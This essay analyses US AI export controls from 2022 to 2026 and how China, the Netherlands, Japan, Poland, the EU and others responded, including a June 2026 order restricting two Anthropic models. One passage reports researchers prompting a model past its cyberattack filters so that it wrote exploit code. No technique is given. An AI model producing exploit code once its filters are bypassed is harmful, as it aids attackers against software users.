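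The most common Chinese complaint was that the yard of restricted technologies kept growing, and it did. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its controls to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just outside the first rules. It also began to require licences for sales to several other countries, because officials worried that Chinese institutions were using chips there, as Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) explains. In June 2024 the Treasury proposed restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. In December the Commerce Department added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need, and put 140 more entities, most of them Chinese, on its restricted list. Officials could defend each step as closing a gap in the last one, but Beijing saw the restrictions accumulating. In a phone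 call in April 2024, Xi told Biden that adding more and more Chinese companies to sanctions lists was creating risks, not "de-risking".

When they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Xi told Biden that "small yard, high fences" was "not what a major country should do", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). He also listed lessons from the previous four years. One was to "match words with actions", since an American government that said one thing and did another would damage its own image and China's trust. Another was to treat each other as equals, and not to deprive the other country of its right to development in order to keep a leading position.

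The second of these is a complaint to Biden about rank. Biden's officials had mostly avoided claiming dominance, so Xi seems to have inferred the hierarchy from the controls. The first suggests that mild wording can do some harm when policy does not match it. But Xi may not have been thinking mainly of Biden, who had two months left in office. PBS's *Biden meets with China's Xi for final time* called it "unmistakable" that the message was for Trump, and the Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* suggested that China was setting ground rules for the next president.

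### What China accepted all the same

On 1 November 2023, a year before Lima, China joined the United States at Bletchley Park in England in the first international statement on the dangers of the most advanced AI. Washington had tightened the chip controls two weeks earlier. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies to deal with them, while "recognising our approaches may differ". The declaration did not oblige China to stop or disclose anything, and because Britain was the host, Chinese officials did not have to accept an American invitation.

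China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, The Independent reported. The statement asked for more than the previous summit's declaration. In it, ministers recognised a role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of dangerous models, and planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gave no reason for China's absence from the list of signatories and said British officials looked forward to working with China. The greater demands are a likely explanation, unlike American rhetoric, which had changed little in the six months between the two summits.

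American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the only round of their AI dialogue under Biden. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese raised American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement. The meeting achieved little given the agreement in San Francisco, though each government explained its view of the risks to the other.

Biden and Xi reached a more definite agreement in Lima, where they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it, so China had moved toward the American position. But the agreement did not provide for inspections or cover AI that might warn of an attack or recommend a response.

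The two governments also described the meeting differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account includes the sentence about nuclear weapons but not this one. Beijing was apparently happier to publicise a narrow promise about nuclear weapons, which both countries have, than a general one about AI, in which it was behind.

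China accepted the Bletchley and Lima texts while condemning the "small yard" export controls. Both texts applied equally to the two powers, and neither required China to give up anything it was known to be doing. Biden's officials helped by proposing any limits at all and by accepting language about equality. The American and Chinese accounts of Lima both include a principle that the two countries should treat each other with respect. This language may have made it easier for Xi to agree, but it had no visible effect on the dispute over chips.

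### Controls first, partners later

The October 2022 controls tested partnership with allies immediately, because Washington introduced them alone. American companies could no longer supply tools to Chinese factories making advanced chips, while Dutch and Japanese competitors could go on selling. American citizens also needed licences to help those factories. American officials admitted that if other countries did not join, the controls would become less effective and American companies would suffer.

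The most important of these competitors was ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. Since 2019, after pressure from Trump's first administration, the Dutch government had withheld a licence to export ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. Biden's officials now wanted to stop Chinese factories from buying the better machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet light. The Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and Nikon stood to lose similar business.

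Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said in November 2022 that the Netherlands would not simply copy the American measures. In January 2023 she said on Dutch television that two years of American pressure did not mean her government would now sign on the dotted line. Biden received the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers at the White House that month, and on 27 January officials from the three countries reached an agreement in Washington but published no text. When reporters asked about the deal, Don Graves, the American deputy commerce secretary, said he could not discuss it and suggested they talk to the Japanese and the Dutch.

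The terms emerged piece by piece:

- On 8 March, Schreinemacher told the Dutch parliament that exporters would need licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. The rule took effect on 1 September.
- On 31 March, Japan's trade ministry announced licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, etching and depositing materials. The rule took effect on 23 July. Exporters got simpler procedures for 42 friendly destinations, and China was not one of them.

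Neither government copied the American ban on citizens helping Chinese factories, and neither named China in its announcement. Schreinemacher gave parliament three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Yasutoshi Nishimura, Japan's trade minister, said his government did not have one country in mind and was meeting its responsibility as a technological nation. Both ministers presented the controls as national decisions and did not ask voters to support American leadership, even leadership shared with allies.

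American discretion helped them do this. If Washington had announced in January that the Dutch and Japanese had complied, Schreinemacher would have found it harder to tell parliament that she had made her own assessment. This is probably the best evidence from the Biden years that American language can make a costly limit easier to accept, though silence helped more than talk of partnership.

The financial cost of the export controls was also lower than it first appeared. ASML said in March 2023 that it expected no material effect on its financial outlook. Chinese customers hurried to buy machines before and after the rules began, and China's share of the company's system sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. But the Dutch and Japanese also faced the risk of retaliation. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its regulation, Beijing announced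 that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

In October 2023 Washington extended its own licensing to two older ASML machines when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over that licensing in September 2024. In December 2024 the Commerce Department introduced a wider Foreign Direct Product Rule for chipmaking tools. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, whose own controls it considered adequate, but not South Korea or Taiwan. By then a government could see that matching the American controls would spare its companies from direct American regulation.

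The United Arab Emirates accepted limits in return for a more direct benefit. Its technology company G42 had links to China, and American officials would not license Nvidia chips for it while those links remained. After months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it did this "in exchange for access to Nvidia chips".

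### Signatures at Seoul and New York

Collecting signatures on declarations was far easier. At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement, almost as many as at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign this time, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. Ten countries and the European Union also signed a leaders' declaration, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. These signatories, a more like-minded group, promised to "protect and promote democratic values".

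The widest agreement came at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus on 21 March 2024. The United States sponsored the resolution and 123 countries co-sponsored it (Lederer, 2024, *The UN adopts a resolution*). The Americans had negotiated the text over several months with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba. The resolution encourages governments to regulate AI so that it is "safe, secure and trustworthy", and to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

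Many governments wanted this second part, and the first committed them to almost nothing. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, points out that the resolution creates no rules, starts no work on a binding treaty and proposes no international body. The resolution also covers only civilian AI. The American declaration on military AI, which Washington drafted alone, had 54 supporters at about the same time. The administration used much the same language for both texts. The difference between 54 and 123 may come from the subject, since armed forces are more sensitive than development aid, or from the months of joint drafting that went into the resolution.

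China obtained a resolution of its own on 1 July 2024, about helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support. That support is weak evidence that countries prefer a text from someone other than the world's leading AI power, because the resolution promised developing countries more of what they wanted and China is itself a powerful sponsor.

Speaking to reporters that day, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and then attacked the Treasury's proposed investment rule, as Lederer (2024) described in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. He said such measures would divide the world over AI standards. His government could welcome American cooperation on a resolution that required no concessions from China while still opposing a restriction that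 hurt it.

### The diffusion rule

One week before Biden left office, his administration issued a regulation that ranked almost every country in the world. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials used their usual language. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, spoke of allies' wish to share in the benefits of AI, and Sullivan spoke of clarity for "our international partners". The White House's fact sheet from the same day, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), stated the goal more bluntly. It was that "the world's AI runs on American rails", wording that Trump's officials could have used almost unchanged.

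American officials worried that Chinese companies were getting advanced chips through third countries, and that negotiating with one buyer at a time, as they had with G42, was too slow. The diffusion rule, announced on 13 January 2025, replaced much of that negotiation with a standard three-tier system.

| Tier | Who was in it | Access to advanced American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No limit |
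| Two | Most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states | A national cap, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
| Three | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none, as before |

The cap let each second-tier country import 790 million units of total processing performance between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). This measure is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. One Nvidia H100, then a standard chip for training AI, scores nearly 16,000, so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s. Officials would approve licences by default until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that.

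Several provisions allowed purchases beyond the cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards it. A government that signed an arrangement aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy could double its allowance to 100,000. A company based in a second-tier country could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met American security standards, and these did not count towards the cap either.

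Large cloud companies based in the United States or a first-tier country could get a single approval to build almost anywhere, as long as they kept most of their chips in those countries. An American company with a million advanced chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and first-tier countries combined. It could have put no more than 70,000 in any one second-tier country. Microsoft could therefore have built a large data centre in Poland more easily than a Polish company could.

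The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, if the developer kept them private and had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model. No model had yet crossed the threshold for control.

Signing earlier declarations did not guarantee a country a place in the top tier. Of the 26 foreign countries on the Seoul ministers' list, the rule put 15 in the second tier, including Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland. It also put 19 of NATO's 32 members there. The Carnegie Endowment warned on the day of the announcement that the rule might look like "the coercive imposition of U.S. values" and might confirm suspicions that Washington wanted to entrench the dominance of American technology companies.

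### Protests from the second tier

Poland protested at once. Krzysztof Gawkowski, its deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, said Washington had not informed his government in advance and "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", as quoted in PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). The Polish embassy asked why the country was in the second tier. A deputy foreign minister called in the American ambassador, who promised more consultations, according to the Polish Foreign Ministry's *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025).

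The immediate material loss to Poland was tiny. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reports that Dariusz Standerski, Gawkowski's deputy, said the country was using less than 10 per cent of its new limit and that the rule would not halt its AI development that year or the next. Poland's chip needs in 2025 alone gave its ministers little reason to object.

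The reactions suggest that countries objected partly to their rank. Polskie Radio ran the headline *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier' alongside Mongolia, Nigeria* (2025). *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, noted that Singapore, a trusted partner, was in the same tier as Yemen. Poles compared themselves with Germany and other western neighbours in the first tier, as Renshon's research on status would predict. Gawkowski appealed to loyalty and equal treatment within the European Union and did not say that Poland was short of chips.

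Material interests also explain some of the anger. Standerski called the cap a long-term problem, and the government had just promised to make Poland a European leader in building AI factories. Investors choosing a site for a large data centre would have noticed which tier a country was in. Piotr Sankowski, a Warsaw computer scientist, objected to both the limits and the ranking. He concluded that second-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence", and could not understand how Poland had been placed among them. Because a country's tier set both its rank and its future access, it is impossible to tell from the Polish protest how much each mattered. The protest is still the strongest sign from these years that officials mind a visible ranking before it does them much material harm.

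The European Union objected mainly to the division of its members, ten of which were in the first tier and 17 in the second, though all 27 belong to a single market. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions" in that market. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the union "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Trump administration, whose vocabulary was the opposite of the Biden administration's, also restricted Europeans' access, with the ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, responded to that administration in almost the same words, as quoted in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI* (2026).

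Switzerland complained and also tried to improve its position. Its economics minister, Guy Parmelin, said that cutting off Swiss researchers would be "an own goal for the US", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*. The government hired Akin Gump, one of the largest lobbying firms in Washington. On 2 April 2025 it also adopted new export controls on sensitive technology to match those of its main trading partners, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025).

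The last step gives little support to the idea that hierarchy attracts followers. The Swiss government said it acted because multilateral negotiations on export controls were deadlocked, and such amendments take time to prepare. At most, the ranking gave Switzerland, as a second-tier country, one more reason to do something it already wanted to do, since the White House had said that first-tier countries had strong systems for protecting technology.

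### "Second-tier status"

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The announcement ended with a promise to "maintain global AI dominance".

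An administration that spoke openly of dominance removed a ranking of countries and cited their status as one reason. That may not have been the deciding reason. Nvidia and Oracle had lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. The Commerce Department also kept its power to decide which countries could buy chips, and promised a replacement rule. But officials evidently thought the complaint about rank was worth repeating, even though their own language placed the United States above every other country.

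Polish officials seem to have cared more about Poland's tier than about that vocabulary. In March 2025, two months after Trump proclaimed the goal of dominance, Standerski said Biden's team had been unable to give a specific reason for the tier. He called talks with the new administration "very constructive" and saw a good chance that Poland would move up (GrayCyan, *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*). Later that year, the European Union accepted American security standards for AI chips as part of a tariff deal (Bermingham, 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*).

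### What governments were paid, and what they paid

The agreements of the Biden years fall into a fairly regular pattern when set beside what each one cost.

| Limit | Cost of accepting | American pressure or payment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | Some sales in China, risk of retaliation | Long lobbying, and the threat of direct American regulation | Accepted in narrower form |
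| G42's break with Chinese technology | Investments and equipment | Nvidia chips | Accepted after months of talks |
| Bletchley Declaration | Very little | None apparent | 28 countries and the EU, including China |
| Seoul ministers' statement | A promise to work on thresholds and testing | None apparent | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| UN resolution of March 2024 | Very little | Help for poorer countries, in principle | Consensus |
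| Lima statement on nuclear weapons | No known change in practice | None apparent | Accepted by both presidents |
| Diffusion rule | Capped imports and a visible lower rank | More chips for those who met American terms | Protests, then withdrawal |

The Dutch, Japanese and Emirati governments accepted significant limits under pressure or in return for benefits, and no government in the table did so because American officials had spoken politely. The texts with many signatories required little of them, and China dropped out when the summit text became more demanding. On this evidence, most of the countries that signed did so because it committed them to little, while pressure and access explain most of the important concessions.

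Wording may still have mattered a little. If an American president had boasted of dominance, Schreinemacher might have lost her argument in the Dutch parliament, and the UN resolution might have drawn fewer co-sponsors. But the steps that visibly helped were practical. American officials let the Dutch and Japanese announce their own controls, and they spent months drafting the UN text with other countries. They gave Poland no such say over its tier. The Polish digital affairs ministry told PAP that nobody had consulted it, but did not complain about American rhetoric.

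## How allies answered the dominance agenda

Polish ministers protested within days when the diffusion rule put their country in the second tier. Six months later, the Action Plan stated the hierarchy much more plainly to allied governments, yet it is hard to find an EU official who answered it directly. Most public objections to its wording came from industry representatives. *EAIF newsletter* listed "colonial language and standards" among the plan's faults. CIJ Europe's *Czech association warns U.S. AI strategy may undermine national tech sovereignty* reported that Lukáš Benzl, head of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, saw in the plan a clear ambition for technological dominance, with consequences for other countries' sovereignty.

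Even these complaints concerned policy as well as rhetoric. EAIF, a European AI industry forum, thought the White House wanted to impose American governance models on the world. It also expected closed American systems to limit research in the countries that bought them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Trump’s AI plan throws a wrench into EU’s tech sovereignty ambitions*, raised a more practical worry, that American companies might sell Nvidia's chips, for which Europe has no alternative, only together with their own cloud services. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, was more optimistic because Trump had removed Biden's chip restrictions, so every EU country could now buy the parts for its planned data centres.

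The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, reacted much more directly a month later, in late August 2025, when Trump threatened new tariffs and export restrictions against countries whose digital rules hit American technology companies. The Commission defended its "sovereign right" to regulate, Liboreiro and Corlin (2025) reported in *EU defends sovereign right to regulate tech against Trump's latest tariff threat*. Its spokeswoman Paula Pinho said the matter was not part of the EU's recent trade agreement with Washington, and her colleague Thomas Regnier said the rules did not single out American firms, according to The Annapurna Express' *EU defends digital sovereignty after Trump threatens tariffs*.

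In its joint statement with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to countries of concern. Within a month of the Action Plan, America's largest group of allies had agreed to a control that Washington wanted. But the United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent in the same document, which explains the concession better than resentment of American leadership or attraction to it.

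### Eighteen days in June 2026

The harshest reactions came almost a year after the plan, when the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two American models. Since April, Anthropic had limited an earlier version of Mythos to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These organisations, members of a programme called Project Glasswing, were supposed to use it to repair their own systems. European officials negotiated for weeks for access, which Anthropic offered them early in June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

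On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters that block requests useful for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the filters. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

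Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need a licence to export or re-export two of its models, or to transfer them within the United States. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

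An administration official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its security, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic replied that the reported weakness was minor. Its tests showed that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order kept very little from a hostile hacker, at least for that task.

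On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users around the world regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

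The Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it chooses, Axios noted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Since neither the State Department nor anyone else had to approve the order, nobody had to consider what it would do to allies before it took effect.

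### What allied leaders objected to

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney answered within two days. He said the loss of Mythos and Fable was the kind of thing that happens when countries rely too much on certain models, and that it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The same Sunday, Regnier called the risks of such models "a shared challenge" and said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

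Regnier objected to the order's unequal treatment of foreigners before it had left Europe worse off than the United States, much as the Poles had objected to their tier. The order treated foreigners differently in law, but Americans had lost the models too, and for the first two weeks foreigners had no less access than they did. Regnier may have expected Washington to let its own companies back in first, as it did on 26 June, or he may have believed that only foreigners had lost access.

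Britain sought an exemption from the US restrictions on access to Anthropic's AI. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House and was told there was "zero chance". DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) also reported that Washington had turned down a British request. If the reports are right, Britain did not get an exemption despite being a close and obliging ally.

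The order dominated the G7 summit that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted in Evian from 15 to 17 June. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw that the most advanced models could be dangerous, but he called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that France and others would not buy models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Ursula von der Leyen took a softer line. She praised American moves to make AI companies act responsibly, then argued that both sides would gain if Europeans could use the best models, Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and a guest at the summit, asked for "broad and inclusive" access.

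Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates did not object to controls on the models, but he wanted partners to have a say in them. He told Axios that the controls should be "synchronized", with partners applying similar standards. Of all these officials, he came closest to describing a coordinated limit.

Carney, Macron, Regnier and Sharaf are not on record as complaining about the word "dominance", although the White House used it while defending the order. Kush Desai, a spokesman, said that the United States was "by far the world leader" in AI and that Trump was committed to its "technological dominance". Trump told Axios that the country's problem was that it was "leading everybody by a lot". Carney and Macron argued about dependence, Regnier about equal treatment, and Sharaf about who makes the rules. Regnier and Sharaf objected to hierarchy, but specifically to hierarchy imposed through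 an enforceable order.

On 1 July, Regnier said of a planned EU–US dialogue on technology that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The dialogue was expected to cover advanced models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity, and a European delegation was then in the United States settling the agenda. The models were already available again, and the Commission was defending its digital laws, as it had the previous August. In the same briefing, Regnier said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

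The June order does not show whether allies would refuse a limit on AI, because Washington restricted an American product on its own authority and did not ask them to accept one. If anything, Macron, von der Leyen and Sharaf sounded readier to discuss controls on powerful models than the Trump administration had been a year earlier, when Vance told the Paris summit he had not come to talk about safety.

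### Trusted partners and shared testing

At Evian, the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models for cyber defence. Unnamed sources who supported the scheme told The National (2026) that Washington should exchange innovations with trusted partners if it did not want China to catch up with American and European technology. Some Europeans were thus using the language of an AI race to seek a better position in it. In their more modest joint statement, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how advanced AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

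The EU had to negotiate with both Anthropic and the White House, because the American government could overrule whatever Anthropic offered, as described in The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

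Britain also lost early access to an American model. Its AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities and helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. Anthropic then left it out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, while giving access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic apparently chose to do this itself, and there is no evidence that Washington ordered it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thought the exclusion was "just the start" and called any British strategy that relied on the institute for more than another two years "unserious".

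Preventing allies' experts from examining AI models could affect limits on those models more than any speech does. A government can hardly agree with Washington on which models are too dangerous to release if its own experts cannot examine them, because it would have to take American findings on trust. Chatham House similarly argued in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens both the evidence and the cooperation that countries would need in a shared crisis.

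Even so, European and American policy on testing moved closer together. On 2 June, Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before release. By early September, the EU was working on its own framework for testing before deployment and for access by trusted partners. Henna Virkkunen told Axios (2026) that the Commission was discussing both with its G7 partners. Allies are having these discussions despite a year and a half of dominance language, and partly because the June order frightened them. They have not agreed on anything yet, and the two frameworks may be hard to combine because the European one would probably be law, while the American one is voluntary.

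### Money for independence, and orders for American chips

Many allied governments were spending on AI of their own, but the dates make it doubtful that this was a response to American rhetoric. Von der Leyen announced InvestAI, the EU's largest programme, at the Paris summit in February 2025. It is supposed to raise up to €200 billion, and the Commission followed it on 9 April with a plan to make Europe a leading "AI continent", according to CSIS's *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*. Both came before the American AI Action Plan. They came after Trump's executive order of 23 January on dominance, but InvestAI was announced less than three weeks after that order, which is too soon for officials to have designed a €200 billion programme in response.

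By April 2026 the EU had 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres for researchers and start-ups, and 13 smaller regional access points, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. The much larger gigafactories were still to come. Clemens Fuest, who heads the German economic institute ifo, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for China.

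In early June 2026, days before the ban, the Commission also presented a package of laws on technological sovereignty that would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. American officials had criticised the package before it appeared, and Regnier replied in May that "it's not about the United States, it's about Europe", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission warns Trump administration* (2026). After the ban, however, Virkkunen said the dispute showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty, and called for the "swift adoption" of the package, as quoted in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the texts.

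The ban probably made such laws easier to pass. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and the nationalists Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those who called for AI sovereignty. The three agree on little else. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, though he gave no figure at Evian.

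Carney had been making a broader case since 20 January 2026, when he urged middle powers to act together in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (giant cloud companies). "Hegemon" is a word about rank, which puts Carney closer than other allied leaders to rejecting hierarchy itself. But most of the speech was about what great powers do, such as using tariffs as leverage and exploiting supply chain vulnerabilities. He gave it during a crisis over Trump's demand for Greenland, a year after Trump began calling Canada a future American state. A sentence in an AI strategy probably mattered little compared with those provocations.

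Canada's spending also began before Biden left office. Carney's predecessor, Justin Trudeau, launched a programme of up to C$2 billion for Canadian computing power in December 2024. Carney's first budget, in November 2025, added about C$926 million over five years for public AI infrastructure.

Much of this money goes to American suppliers. On 31 October 2025, Nvidia announced that South Korea's government and largest companies would install more than 260,000 of its chips. The government wanted about 50,000 of them for a national programme to develop Korean models. Seoul was seeking independence from American models by becoming more dependent on American chips. The EU's $40 billion purchase would have much the same effect.

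According to GPPi, Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens also showed some enthusiasm, at least in principle, for joining the American AI Exports Program when Washington asked for comments. These companies make networks, electrical equipment or business software and could sell more of them alongside American chips. GPPi also thought that European governments, which worry about those chips, had become more anxious about digital sovereignty since the programme began.

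Britain went furthest in tying its plans to American companies. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, and American technology firms promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. The White House's rhetoric about AI had not changed since the signing, but in December Washington suspended work on the deal because of trade disagreements, including over Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

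The June ban angered allies and could have changed these habits, but they still wanted America's best models in July. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thought the ban had made the export programme irrelevant. He told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the government's readiness to remove those models "from all foreign use" showed that decision-makers no longer cared about the programme's strategy. Anton Leicht expected Chinese models, especially those that buyers can run themselves, to become an attractive backup for some purposes. But he added that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

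### Export controls after the Action Plan

Controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China are a better test because Washington needs allies to do something that costs them money. The record after July 2025 is mixed, and Japan, the Netherlands and the United States each had other reasons for what they did.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. The rule covered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips. The Dutch government took control of key decisions there, citing poor management. American pressure was part of the reason, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. China retaliated, and the resulting chip shortage stopped production at Honda factories as far away as Mexico. Washington then delayed the rule. If it asked for another favour, Dutch ministers would remember that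 it had reconsidered after the Netherlands took the risk.

Japan tightened its export controls twice. It overhauled its supplementary controls in October 2025, and on 14 February 2026 it added equipment containing a kind of reprogrammable chip, according to Hamamoto, who writes for the Japanese compliance company TIMEWELL. These changes are weak evidence against the view that American talk of dominance repels allies, because there is no sign that Washington asked for them and Tokyo had its own reasons to be wary of China. In January 2026 Beijing announced export controls aimed specifically at Japan, and two more lists followed on 24 February. Japan's trade ministry, METI, called the measures "entirely unacceptable".

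American trade policy was also causing trouble for Japan in the same month. After the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, he announced a 10 per cent replacement and then said he would raise it to 15. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026) records reporters questioning the Japanese trade minister about this on the day of the new Chinese lists. Japan had reasons both to move closer to Washington, because of Chinese coercion, and to keep its distance, because of American tariffs, so its export controls are weak evidence of the effect of American rhetoric about dominance.

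The clearest refusal came from the Netherlands, in response to a bill in Congress. Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to TIMEWELL. Neither chamber had passed it by July. The bill would direct the administration to negotiate with allies until they adopted controls as strict as America's, which would mean refusing nearly all sales of certain chipmaking tools to China and possibly repairs to machines already there. If allies did not comply by a deadline, the United States would apply its own law to their exports.

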